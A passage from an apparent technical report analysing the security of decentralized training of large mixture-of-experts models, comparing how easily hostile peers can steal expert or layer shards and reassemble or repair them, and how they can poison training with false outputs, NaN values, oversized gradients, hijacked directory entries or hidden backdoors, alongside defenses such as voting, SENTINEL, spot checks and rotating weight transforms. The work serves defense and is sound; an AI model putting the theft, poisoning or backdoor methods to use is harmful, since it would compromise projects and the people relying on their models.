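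FlexOlmo's design also makes a stolen expert more useful. The shared layers are public and never change, so someone who copied only the math expert and its router row could add them to the public model and probably get most of the improvement in math without anything from the other owners.

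## Expert shards and layer shards compared

A project that trains a large model on strangers' machines can give each peer a few experts or a few whole layers. Neither split gives one peer the whole model, but a thief can leave, rejoin under a new name and copy a different piece each time. The two splits differ in how many pieces the thief needs and in how well the model works when some are missing.

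### What one peer holds

The table compares one expert of DeepSeek-V3 with one stage of a 20-stage pipeline for the same model. Most stages have three layers. The figures are based on two bytes per weight for storage and 14 for training, as before.

| | One layer shard | One expert shard |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Three whole layers, including 768 experts, three routers and all the attention weights | One expert |
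| Storage | 69 GB | 88 MB |
| Memory for training | 483 GB | 0.6 GB |
| Share of the model | 5% | 0.007% |
| Pieces in a full set | 20 | 14,848, plus the routers and shared layers |

The host of a stage needs seven data-center cards with 80 GB each, whereas one gaming card is enough for a dozen experts.

A layer shard includes its own routers and shared layers, so a thief who has all 20 stages has a working model. With expert shards, the thief would still need another 34 GB of routers and shared layers after collecting all 14,848 experts.

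### The chance of a full set

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, calculate how likely a thief is to collect a whole pipeline. The thief controls a share p of the computers in the network, each stage has R copies, and the network assigns computers to stages at random. In one round of assignments, the thief misses all R copies of a given stage with probability (1 − p)^R. After T rounds, the chance of having obtained that stage at least once is

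q = 1 − (1 − p)^(RT)

This probability is called the coverage. With S stages, the thief has the complete pipeline with probability q^S.

Long and colleagues expect p to be between 0.001% and 1%, R between 3 and 100, and S between about 10 and 100. They count T in time steps, which can run into the millions, and conclude that theft becomes almost certain. But a computer that stays in the same stage gives the thief nothing new, so T should count only the times the network reassigns computers. The formula also leaves out the paper's own defense, which makes shards copied at different times incompatible.

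The same formula works for experts if the network places each one separately and at random. The following table is this report's own calculation, with p = 1% and R = 3.

| Reassignments (T) | Coverage (q) | Chance of a complete 20-stage pipeline | Average share of experts held | Chance of having all 14,848 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.5 | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 in 10⁴⁴⁷⁰ |
| 77 | 0.9 | 12% | 90% | 1 in 10⁶⁷⁹ |
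| 153 | 0.99 | 82% | 99% | 1 in 10⁶⁵ |
| 306 | 0.9999 | 99.8% | 99.99% | 23% |

At the same coverage, both thieves have copied the same amount on average. At q = 0.5, one has about 10 of the 20 stages and the other has about 7,424 experts. The number of stages varies a lot between attempts, but the number of experts would be between 7,305 and 7,543 in 95% of them. The thief copying experts is therefore almost certain to have close to half of them and not the full set.

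The number of missing shards halves every 23 reassignments, so the thief can eventually collect a full set of experts. The thief is more likely than not to have every expert after 331 reassignments, about three times the 113 needed for the pipeline.

A 1% share requires a large operation in either case. With three copies of each expert, it means hosting 445 experts at a time on 37 gaming cards. In the pipeline, it means running one seven-card server that is in use 60% of the time. Someone with a single gaming card would need about 860 reassignments to see half of the experts, which would take more than two years with daily reassignment.

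### Bundles and assignments that aren't random

A network would probably move experts in bundles. If each bundle fills a 12 GB card, there are 1,238 shards instead of 14,848. Larger bundles make a full set easier to collect but the thief's share less predictable.

| What each shard contains | Number of shards | Chance of a full set at q = 0.99 | Share of experts held at q = 0.5, in 95% of attempts |
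|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 14,848 | 1 in 10⁶⁵ | 49% to 51% |
| Twelve experts | 1,238 | 1 in 250,000 | 47% to 53% |
| All the experts of one layer | 58 | 56% | 37% to 63% |
| Three whole layers | 20 | 82% | 28% to 72% |

Which experts share a bundle also matters. If each bundle has experts from many layers, losing one removes only a few from each of those layers, and the routers can pick other experts instead. If a bundle has all the routed experts of one layer, losing it leaves that layer with only its shared expert.

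The formula assumes that obtaining one shard doesn't affect the chance of obtaining another. If it does, the thief still holds a share q of the model on average, but the chance of a full set changes. For example, if most of the stages run on machines rented from the same cloud company, a thief who breaks into that company could get all of those stages at once. In the extreme case, where the thief gets either every stage or none, the chance of a complete pipeline at q = 0.5 rises from one in a million to 50%.

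Letting hosts choose their shards helps a thief even more, because the thief never has to copy the same one twice. Petals servers choose their own layers, and a thief who could do that here could copy the whole pipeline in 20 visits. Hivemind hosts can choose their experts, so a thief with one gaming card would need 1,238 batches to copy every expert, provided each new host receives trained weights. With random assignment, the thief would need about 5,700 batches to copy even 99% of the experts.

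*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public example of a pipeline on strangers' machines. Pluralis trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model, split into seven pipeline stages, over 40 days. The 330 contributed computers joined 669 times in total and left 607 times. A central server called the Authorizer assigned newcomers to the stages that had too few machines, rather than assigning them at random or letting them choose.

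This rule can hinder a thief who leaves a stage and rejoins, because the thief may well be sent back to the same stage, which is now short of a machine. Long and colleagues expect the same in their own design. But the rule can help a thief who keeps the old machines running and adds new ones. The new machines are more likely to get different stages, since the first ones are no longer short of machines.

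If the assignments had been random, a thief would have needed 18 joins on average to see all seven stages, which is less than 3% of the joins in that run. Seven stages are few enough for a determined outsider to collect, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. Pluralis also saved checkpoints of the run on its own servers, apparently covering every stage.

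### Models with missing layers

A thief who has all but one of the pipeline stages is missing three consecutive layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the thief can skip the missing layers and pass the vector directly to the next stage.

The damage depends on which layers are missing. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) divided four dense models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into groups of two layers and tested about 53,000 versions with different groups removed. For 15 of the 67 groups, removing that group alone more than doubled the model's perplexity. Most of these groups were near the start of the model.

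They also found that removing neighboring layers usually does more damage than removing the same layers one at a time would suggest. When they removed four to six groups, removing the best single block left perplexity 18% to 588% higher than removing the best choice of scattered layers. This is bad for a pipeline thief, whose missing layers always come in blocks.

Removing even one layer can badly damage some models. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the 16th layer of OLMo, an open dense model, cut its average accuracy on ten datasets by 66%. Removing the 14th layer cut accuracy on math by about 41% but on code by only about 1%.

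As with missing experts, multiple-choice tests make the damage from a missing layer look smaller than written answers do. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that removing an early layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice math by at most six percentage points. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), the models had to write out solutions and code, and removing just one layer sometimes caused a sharp drop. Removing other layers made almost no difference, including early ones in a Qwen model and some deep ones in a Llama model.

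Losing a similar share of the experts is much less risky for the thief. At q = 0.99, an expert thief lacks about 150 of the 14,848 experts. When Li and colleagues removed a slightly larger share of DeepSeek-V3's experts, one in 64, its average score fell only from 68.3 to 67.9. With one in 16 removed, the average was 67.8. The main danger for the thief is losing one of the few super experts. If all ten super experts in DeepSeek-R1 are routed experts, the thief would get all of them in 90% of attempts at q = 0.99.

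Experts also matter less in some layers than in others. *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could lose half the experts in its last five layers and still give good or similar answers to 419 of 500 prompts, while its early and middle layers were fragile. A thief with a random set of experts lacks a small share of them in each of these layers, whereas a thief missing one stage lacks three of the layers entirely.

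### Bridging a gap with a linear map

A thief may be able to repair a missing stage cheaply. Su, Xiang and colleagues used an existing method that replaces a block of missing layers with a single matrix. Let M be the feed-forward output of the last layer before the gap, Y the rest of that layer's output, and H the vector that the missing block would have produced. The method finds the matrix B that brings

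Y + MB

as close as possible to H on sample text. Calculating B took only 128 passages of 256 tokens and no further training of the model. Without the matrices, perplexity was about four times higher on average.

With this repair, losing a single block of consecutive layers becomes close to the best case instead of close to the worst, because one matrix can replace the whole block. When the removed layers were carefully chosen and the gaps repaired, Qwen3.8-27B kept 92% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice tests without 16 of its 64 layers, and 82% without 24.

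However, a thief can't choose which layers are missing. When another method removed the first 16 layers of Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 42.2% even after repair, compared with about 35% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B still scored 67.1% and 68.4% on general knowledge after losing a quarter of their layers from deep in the model. When important middle layers were missing, they scored between 24% and 28%, about the same as guessing.

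The thief also needs matching activations from both sides of the gap. Someone who hosted both neighboring stages at the same time could record them. In Agora, a trainer could record them alone, because trainers pass each batch between stages and so handle every stage's input and output. A trainer needs no graphics card. If outsiders can run trainers, one of them could collect the examples needed to repair any gap except one at the start, where there is no earlier layer to adjust.

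### Rebuilding and retraining a missing stage

With more computing power, the thief can put a new stage in the gap and train it. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, developed a way for honest projects to do this when every copy of a stage disappears. The new stage starts as a weighted average of its two neighbors:

Wᵢ = (aWᵢ₋₁ + bWᵢ₊₁) / (a + b)

Here W is a stage's weights, and a and b are the squared lengths of the two neighbors' latest gradients, so the neighbor that is still changing more counts for more in the average. In the paper's tests, averaging worked better than copying one neighbor, and copying worked much better than starting from random weights.

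Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model split into six stages and simulated a 16% chance per hour that a stage would fail. After 30,000 training steps, the model's perplexity was 17.6, compared with 16.1 without failures. The recovery method can't rebuild the first or last stage, or two neighboring stages that fail together. A second version reached 17.1 and can also rebuild the first and last stages. It can do this only because the project sometimes swapped the order of those stages and their neighbors during training, which a thief who joins later can't arrange.

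Even with these limits, a thief could repair many incomplete pipelines. At q = 0.9, the thief has a complete 20-stage pipeline in 12% of attempts, but in 69% the pipeline is complete or has only isolated gaps away from the two ends. At q = 0.5, the 69% falls to 0.6%.

Averaging may work less well in a mixture-of-experts model. Expert 40 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 40 in the next, so averaging them could produce an expert that does neither job. Copying one neighbor's experts and routers together would avoid this. Blagoev and colleagues tested only dense models, and their models kept training throughout, so the results don't show how much training a thief would need to repair one gap.

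Whether a repaired copy counts as a successful theft depends on how much computing power the repair takes. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) calls a model unextractable if nobody can obtain a usable version with less computing power than training it from scratch would take. Long and colleagues' 2026 paper uses a looser standard. It considers a thief who freezes the stolen stages and trains only the missing ones, and suggests that individual attackers and groups would very likely be unable to do this if it took more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training.

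For a model like DeepSeek-V3, that threshold seems too low. Its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, based on 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion tokens. A tenth of that would take 31 data-center cards ten months at 400 trillion operations per second each, which a small company could afford.

Nobody seems to have measured how much it costs to retrain one missing stage out of 20 in a large model. The closest results suggest that the cost rises steeply with the number of gaps:

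- Hinostroza and colleagues removed random layers from LLaMA-3-8B and then fine-tuned it. With a quarter of the layers missing, it did about as well as versions with carefully chosen layers removed, which scored around 60 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With half missing, it scored 20.5, and with three quarters missing, 9.4.
- SlimQwen recovered much of its quality with further training, even though it had lost a quarter of its layers as well as half its experts.
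- In *Taylor Unswift* (2024), an attempt to relearn the feed-forward weights of Llama-3-8B from the original model's outputs ended with a perplexity of about 260, compared with 12.7 for the original. Longer training might have done better.
- Long and colleagues' defense leaves a thief with a full set of layers that don't fit together, and repairing such a model took about 60% of the computing power needed to train it from scratch.

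A thief who lacks one or two middle stages therefore has a realistic chance of repairing the model, but one who lacks half of the stages would probably have to redo much of the original training.

### Which split exposes more

The answer depends mainly on who holds the shared layers, because stolen experts are of little use without them. The table assumes the expert thief has the same coverage as the pipeline thief.

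| Who holds the shared layers and routers | Expert thief's chance of having all of them | Split that exposes more |
|---|---|---|
| Every trainer, and anyone can become one | Close to 100% | Expert shards |
| Strangers, in 25 separate pieces | 7% at q = 0.9, 78% at q = 0.99 | About equal |
| Only machines the project can trust | Close to zero | Layer shards |

The first row describes a project that runs Learning@home for a model like DeepSeek-V3 and keeps its trainers in agreement by averaging. At q = 0.9, an expert thief almost certainly has a model that works nearly as well as the original, unless important super experts are missing. A pipeline thief with the same coverage has a complete model only 12% of the time, but might be able to repair an incomplete one in many other cases. At q = 0.99 the difference is small, but the pipeline thief is much more likely than the expert thief to have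 an exact copy.

At q = 0.5, neither thief has a good general model. With a random half of its experts, DeepSeek-V3 lost most of its ability to write long answers, but it still works to some extent and gives the thief a starting point for further training. Ten random stages out of 20 are much less useful.

The right half of a model's experts can be valuable to a thief. *OMP-MoE* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B with a well-chosen half of its experts averaged 64.3% on eight tests, compared with 60.7% for the dense Qwen3-4B. A thief who also runs a trainer can rank the experts and, in a network like Hivemind, ask to host the best ones. Expert shards therefore expose the model most when hosts can choose their experts and trainers are unvetted.

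Dividing the shared layers among untrusted peers removes much of the expert thief's advantage. The 25 pieces work like another pipeline, in which a missing piece leaves several layers without attention. The expert thief then depends on chance to collect the 25 pieces, just as the pipeline thief depends on chance to collect the 20 stages.

A layer split is riskier than an expert split that keeps the shared layers on trusted machines, because every stolen stage includes the attention and routers that belong to its experts. A thief who took all of the experts from an expert split would still have to train 17 billion shared weights to go with them. However, keeping the shared layers on trusted machines requires the very fast connections estimated earlier, so a project on home connections may not have this option.

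A pipeline with fewer stages is also easier to steal in full. At q = 0.9, a thief has the complete pipeline 48% of the time with seven stages, as in Pluralis's run, compared with 12% for 20 stages. If hosts can pick their own stages, the thief needs only enough memory and time to visit each stage once.

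## Wrong answers and harmful updates from hostile peers

A hostile peer can damage a model as well as copy its weights. In Learning@home, an expert server can return false outputs or gradients to a trainer, and a trainer can send false gradients to an expert server, whose expert then learns from them. A peer can also take an honest host's place by writing false entries in the directory.

Ryabinin and Gusev warn that one expert returning invalid numbers could spoil the output of the whole network and damage other experts through the gradients. They argue that mixture-of-experts layers offer some protection because a malicious expert affects only the small share of inputs that pass through it.

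### How many tokens meet a hostile expert

The share of inputs that a hostile expert receives depends on the layout. In DeepSeek-V3, about 3% of tokens go to each expert, so the argument appears to hold for a single expert. In Learning@home's own language test, each layer had 16 experts and used four at a time, so one hostile expert would have received a quarter of the inputs.

The protection also weakens quickly as the number of hostile experts grows. A token in DeepSeek-V3 makes 8 × 58 = 464 expert calls. If a share p of the experts is hostile and routing is even, the chance that a token meets at least one of them is

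1 − (1 − p)^464

| Hostile experts | Share of all experts | Average hostile calls per token | Tokens that meet at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 37% |
| 148 | 1% | 4.6 | 99% |

If each gaming card holds a dozen experts, hosting 15 experts takes two cards and hosting 148 takes 13. Kimi K3 makes 1,472 expert calls per token, so if 0.1% of its experts were hostile, 77% of tokens would pass through at least one of them.

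Even 3% underestimates the effect of a single hostile expert, because attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. A false output for one token can change how all later layers process the rest of the text. If the router treated each token independently, it would have a 96% chance of sending at least one token in a 100-token text to a given expert. Real texts use the experts less evenly, so more of them would never reach that expert, but one hostile expert could still affect far more than 3% of texts.

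### What averaging does and doesn't prevent

The trainer multiplies each output by its gate value, which limits the harm from a false output of normal size. If expert j should return fⱼ(x) but returns e instead, the error in the layer's output is

gⱼ(x) (e − fⱼ(x))

At the average gate value of 1/8, a host that returns the negative of the correct output causes an error a quarter the size of one expert's output. A host that returns zeros causes an error half that size, which is about as harmful as a missing expert.

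Zeros are far more damaging in a pipeline. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on a language model split into 16 stages. A quarter of the workers in each stage were hostile, though not all of them attacked at once. When they sent zeros in place of activations, the loss after training was 11.76 instead of 3.82. A model that gave each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability would have about the same loss. A pipeline worker passes on the token's entire vector, so zeros erase everything the earlier layers computed, whereas an expert supplies only part of what its layer adds to that vector.

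But a hostile host can return outputs much larger than normal. If it returns a vector a thousand times longer than usual, multiplying by a gate value of 1/8 still leaves it 125 times the normal length. Transformers typically rescale each token's vector before the next layer, which keeps the numbers from growing, but the false output still outweighs everything else in the vector. Several hosts working together can also push the vector in the same direction at different layers, so their errors add up.

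Averaging does not protect against invalid numbers. Computers use a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as zero divided by zero, and any sum or product that includes NaN is also NaN. A single NaN output makes the token's vector invalid, attention spreads the NaN to later tokens, and backpropagation then produces invalid gradients. An expert that updates its weights with those gradients then returns NaN to every trainer that calls it.

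The gate values don't limit false gradients either. The trainer applies them only to the gradients it sends, so a hostile host can return a gradient of any size, which then reaches the shared weights and experts in the layers below.

The router may learn to avoid a bad expert during training. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *When MoE Meets Blockchain*, trained an image classifier with ten experts on ten simulated hosts. Three of the hosts were hostile and sometimes added random noise to their experts. During training, the router used those three experts much less, but the model's accuracy still suffered and the other experts had to process more of the inputs. When the hosts turned hostile only after training, the router kept choosing their experts because it was no longer learning. A host could therefore behave well during training and cheat once people start using the model.

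### Harmful gradients from a trainer

Hivemind's server updates an expert after every backward batch. The library also lets a program call a single expert by name, without a router. An attacker therefore doesn't need the 240 GB of memory that a real trainer for DeepSeek-V3 would need, or even any text. A backward request needs only two vectors of the right length. A 100-megabit connection can send about 435 of these requests per second, as many as a server with the same connection can receive.

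The attacker can push the expert's output for a given input in any direction by choosing the gradient. A simple attack is to reverse the sign of real gradients, so that the expert unlearns what it learned from other trainers.

A very large gradient can also damage an expert by slowing its later learning. Hivemind's default update rule, Adam, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. With PyTorch's usual settings for Adam, one gradient a million times larger than normal moves a weight by about 32 times the step size in total, which may not ruin the expert. But the average stays inflated for around 20,000 updates, during which the expert learns almost nothing from honest trainers.

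Hivemind's optional limit on gradient size would prevent this, but it is off by default. The limit also applies to the combined gradient of a batch, which the server assembles from several trainers' requests. If one request's gradient is enormous, the limit shrinks the honest gradients along with it, and the attacker still decides the direction of the update. Limiting each request's gradient before the server combines them would be safer.

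A trainer can also do all the calculations correctly on text written to teach the model something harmful. A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *BadMoE* (2025) describes how to hide one in experts that the target task rarely uses. Ordinary tests seldom run those experts on text that would reveal the backdoor.

### False entries in the directory

An attacker can affect many experts without hosting any of them. According to Hivemind's DHT guide, every peer can store entries, and peers always prefer the entry with the later expiration time. In an older version of Hivemind, a host's announcement expires after five minutes by default. Suppose an attacker stores an entry for the expert "ffn.2.6" with its own address and an expiration time a year away. The peers that hold this entry then refuse the honest host's renewals, which have earlier expiration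 times, and trainers call the attacker instead of the honest host.

The attacker doesn't need the expert's weights to exploit this. It can return random numbers, or pass each request on to the honest host and read the activations. It can also return the honest host's answers and change only a few.

This attack works only if peers accept entries from anyone. A project can prevent it by giving each host a cryptographic key and having peers reject changes that the expert's registered host hasn't signed. But signatures don't stop an attacker from registering new experts.

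An attacker can also control the peers that store the entry. By default, the older version of Hivemind stores each entry on five peers. Someone who registers five peers with IDs very close to the hash of "ffn.2.*" can hide that row's experts or list only hostile ones. Signatures can stop these peers from forging entries but not from withholding them.

In an Internet Research Task Force document on peer-to-peer networks, Schulzrinne describes controlling who may join as a first step toward security. Most defenses assume that hostile nodes are a small fraction of the network, but an open volunteer project can't enforce that limit if one person can register thousands of peers.

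### Checking the numbers themselves

Hivemind's trainer has a setting, detect_anomalies, that checks for NaN and infinite values. It is off by default. Turning it on would catch the invalid numbers described above, but a hostile host can avoid it by returning finite but incorrect numbers. The server documentation lists no similar check on what trainers send.

Ryabinin and Gusev suggest that a trainer could compare several experts' replies and ignore outliers, such as unusually large gradients. They add that such methods need careful design to avoid harmful side effects. One likely side effect is losing important experts, since experts are supposed to differ from each other. A simple size limit would also cut off the extremely large values that the model needs from the super experts Su and colleagues found.

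### Several hosts for each expert

Comparing several hosts that run the same expert is more reliable, because honest hosts should return the same answer. Zhu and colleagues use this method in a system called B-MoE, which stores its router on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain and check. For each batch, every host downloads all the experts the router chose, runs them and submits the results. The computers that maintain the blockchain compare the results for each expert and accept the most common one. After a training step, the hosts submit short fingerprints (hashes) of the updated experts, and the computers again accept the most common version.

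The tests used ten small experts, ten hosts and three experts per image, all on one machine with two graphics cards. The hostile hosts worked together to submit identical false results. B-MoE's accuracy in training was almost the same as without an attack. Zhu and colleagues report that its accuracy gains over ordinary distributed experts under attack were 45% on pictures of clothes and 67% on small color photos. For models attacked after training, the gains were 66% and 44%. Once more than half the hosts were hostile, the false results won the vote and accuracy dropped sharply.

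B-MoE is also slower, and every host repeats the same work. Each training round uses 1,000 images, and each image uses three of the ten experts, so practically every round needs all ten. Each host therefore downloads the whole model repeatedly. For DeepSeek-V3, each host would have to download 1.3 terabytes of experts, which defeats the purpose of dividing them among hosts and lets every host copy the full set.

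A version for Learning@home that uses fewer resources would assign three or five hosts to each expert and have the trainer call all of them. The table shows the effect for DeepSeek-V3 if the network assigns hosts at random and hostile hosts return identical false answers.

| Hosts per expert | Traffic per token | Tokens that receive a false result, 0.1% of hosts hostile | 1% hostile | 10% hostile |
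|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 MB | 37% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 3 | 100 MB | 0.14% | 13% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 167 MB | less than 0.001% | 0.5% | 98% |

Placing each expert on three hosts helps a great deal against a small number of attackers, but it triples traffic that is already too heavy for home connections. It also gives a thief three chances instead of one to receive each expert.

Voting works much less well if hosts can choose which experts they host, as they can in Hivemind. Suppose each expert has three hosts and an attacker holds 1% of the places, or 445. If the network assigned those places at random, the attacker would have a majority for about four experts. An attacker who can choose could take two places on each of 222 experts and win the vote for all of them, and 99.9% of tokens would be routed to at least one of those experts.

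Honest hosts may also return slightly different numbers, because different graphics cards can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The trainer then has to accept small differences, and an attacker can hide small errors among them. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to run a model so that its output doesn't depend on which machine does each operation. With that method, any difference between two hosts with the same weights would indicate error or fraud. During training, hosts would also have to apply the same updates in the same order to each copy of an expert, or the copies' weights would diverge.

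### SENTINEL

Repeating all the work halves a network's speed, from about 13,000 to 6,500 tokens per second in Dolatabadi and colleagues' comparison. Their method, SENTINEL, avoids this by looking for unusual activations and gradients. They designed it for pipelines in which several workers host each stage. Trusted computers between the stages, called verifiers, keep a running average of what the workers send:

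mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average activation from the stage's workers at step t, and β is 0.9, so the running average changes slowly. A second running average follows the gradients, with β at 0.8. The verifier measures how far each worker's numbers are from the average in four ways, including the size of the difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. It compares these distances with recent honest ones and adjusts its limits to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%. A worker is banned after exceeding a limit five times, or at once if it exceeds one a hundredfold. A run of 100 clean steps removes one violation.

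The main tests used 128 workers, a quarter of them hostile, to train a model with 600 million parameters. Only honest workers took part in the first 1,000 of the 5,000 training steps, so that the verifiers could learn what was normal.

| Attack | Hostile workers caught | Final loss without checks | Final loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none present | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
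| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Noise added to activations | 92% | 3.89 | 3.83 |
| Gradients from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Signs flipped in 1% of each gradient | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too small to detect do little harm, and they prove that the final error is at most proportional to the detection threshold. But the harm can still be significant, since workers that the verifiers never caught produced a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82, which raises perplexity from about 46 to 54.

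SENTINEL also worked on two small mixture-of-experts models. In a billion-parameter model with DeepSeek-V3's design, it caught 97% of the hostile workers, and the loss was 3.42, compared with 3.39 without an attack. In a model with a Llama 4 design, it caught 92%, but about a quarter of the workers it flagged were honest. These tests split the models into pipeline stages, so they don't show whether the method can monitor individual experts.

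### Applying SENTINEL to experts

Memory wouldn't be an obstacle, because two running averages for each of DeepSeek-V3's 14,848 experts would total 213 million numbers, which fit in less than 1 GB. Learning@home's trainers already receive every expert's replies, so they could check the replies without a separate verifier.

The statistics would be much less reliable for an expert. A pipeline stage processes every token, while an expert in DeepSeek-V3 processes about one in 32. An average over 1/32 as many tokens varies about 5.7 times as much by chance, so the limits would have to be looser and more false answers would pass.

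An expert's inputs are also uneven. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* found that in one layer of OLMoE, text with a narrow vocabulary used only 28 of 64 experts, while a varied passage used 52. Some experts would therefore receive nothing for a while and then a burst of text on one subject. Their average output could change sharply even if the peer hosting them is honest. The averages would be least reliable for rarely used experts, which are good places for a backdoor.

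SENTINEL also assumes that fewer than half the workers in each stage are hostile. If an expert's only host is hostile, this assumption fails, and the host's own answers determine what the verifier considers normal. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many hostile workers a network can tolerate if it assigns workers at random. For 14,848 experts and a 1% risk of failure, the formula gives no guarantee with fewer than 29 hosts per expert. The formula is cautious, and five hosts per expert would usually be enough if only 1% of workers were hostile, but even five would multiply the traffic.

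Even with plenty of data, averages can miss answers that are wrong for individual tokens. A host could compute all the outputs correctly but return them in the wrong order, giving each token another token's answer without changing the average. No one appears to have tested SENTINEL against this attack or on separately hosted experts.

In SENTINEL's design, the project controls the verifiers, which it can afford to do because each costs an estimated 15 cents per hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. In an open Learning@home network, however, the trainers are strangers too. Checking the experts' replies protects honest trainers, but it doesn't protect the experts from hostile trainers.

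### Spot checks and proofs

To catch wrong answers for individual tokens, someone has to repeat the calculation. Repeating only a random 1% of calls would add little traffic. A host that falsifies 100 answers would escape detection 37% of the time, and one that falsifies 500 would escape less than 1% of the time. Hosts must not be able to tell checks from normal work, and *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for running models split by layers, prevents this by using the same messages for both.

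Spot checks find persistent cheating, but they may find it too late to protect training. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks do their damage within a few steps. A banned attacker can also return under a new name unless joining is expensive.

Cryptographic proofs could let a trainer check every answer without repeating the work. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method in which a host commits to the routing choices and each expert's activations, so that an audit can reveal a skipped or substituted expert. For Mixtral with two of eight experts active, producing the proof took 95 milliseconds and checking it took 12. The method suits a finished model, whose weights don't change. During training, the host would have to commit to new weights after every backward batch and prove that it had updated them correctly. Even then, the proof would show only that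 the host had followed the trainer's instructions, so an expert trained on a hostile trainer's gradients would still pass the check.

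## Ways to protect weights held by hostile peers

None of these checks stops a peer from copying weights, because it can copy them and still return correct answers. A project that wants to keep its weights secret can instead try to make the copies useless. Long and colleagues do this for pipelines by repeatedly rewriting the weights, so that pieces copied at different times don't work together.

### How time-varying transforms work

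Suppose one part of a network ends by multiplying its result by a matrix V, and the next part, on another computer, begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. The two hosts then do the following:

1. The first host generates a random square matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, and sends them to the second host.
2. The first host replaces V with VT, and the second replaces U with T⁻¹U.
3. Both hosts delete T and T⁻¹.
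4. After a set time, such as 30 seconds, they start again with a new random matrix.

The whole network still computes the same function because T and T⁻¹ cancel: (VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU. Only the activation passed between the two hosts changes.

The table shows two rounds with 2 × 2 matrices and the input (1, 1). A semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The first transform is [0 1; −1 0], which rotates a vector by 90 degrees, and the second is [0 1; 1 0], which swaps the vector's two numbers.

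| | First host's matrix | Second host's matrix | Activation sent | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | [1 2; 3 1] | [2 0; 1 1] | (4, 3) | (11, 3) |
| After the first transform | [−2 1; −1 3] | [−1 −1; 2 0] | (−3, 4) | (11, 3) |
| After the second transform | [1 −2; 3 −1] | [2 0; −1 −1] | (4, −3) | (11, 3) |
| Thief's mixture | [−2 1; −1 3] | [2 0; −1 −1] | (−3, 4) | (−10, −4) |

The thief in the last row copied the first matrix after one transform and the second after two, so the copies don't fit together and the output is wrong. To make them fit, the thief needs the product of all the transforms between the two copies. Hosts see each new transform before they delete it, so a thief could connect two consecutive versions. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait for two transforms before they start work.

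A transformer layer adds its input to its output, but these are in different coordinates once each has its own transform. Long and colleagues insert an extra matrix that converts one to the other and so depends on both transforms. As a result, a thief has to collect all the stages within three consecutive transforms. By their formula, a thief with 1% of the computers in a network running a 20-stage pipeline, with three copies of each stage, still has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success after a million transforms, even if the network reassigns every computer at each transform. Without transforms, the same thief has an 82% chance after 153 reassignments.

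### Test results for dense models

Rounding errors build up when a host multiplies the same weights by thousands of matrices. Long and colleagues limit this by using random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. During inference, each host also keeps a high-precision copy of its weights on disk, applies the transforms to that copy and loads a rounded version onto the graphics card. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B was almost unchanged after 10,000 transforms, but without the high-precision copy, the 16-bit versions eventually became unusable.

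Long and colleagues estimate that a transform every 30 seconds adds about 3% to the time Llama-3.2-1B takes to answer, 0.1% to its network traffic and 10% to its memory use. One transform took about 0.05 seconds, which would add less than 0.2% to the answer time, so the 3% may include a separate transform for each of the model's 16 layers.

Applying a transform every 100 training steps added 1.6% to the training time and less than 1% to the memory used. Three sizes of GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, ended within 0.01 of the loss they reached in ordinary training. The method doesn't work with Adam, the default update rule in Hivemind's expert servers. Adam keeps an average of squared gradients, which a host can't convert to the new coordinates because squaring removes the signs. Long and colleagues used Muon, a newer rule that doesn't need this average.

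A test of the defense used a copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose layers had all gone through different transforms. Its perplexity was above 60,000, about as bad as random weights. Retraining it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a new model to the same level, and reaching 17 took about 80%.

These percentages may not apply to a model with much longer training. The new model needed only 20 billion tokens to reach a perplexity of 17, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. If mismatched pieces of V3 needed a hundred times as many tokens to repair, that would be only 14% of the original training. Also, no two neighboring layers matched in the test, and a thief who copied several neighboring stages at the same time would have fewer mismatches to repair.

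All the models were dense, and Long and colleagues simulated the network on a single machine.

### Applying transforms to experts

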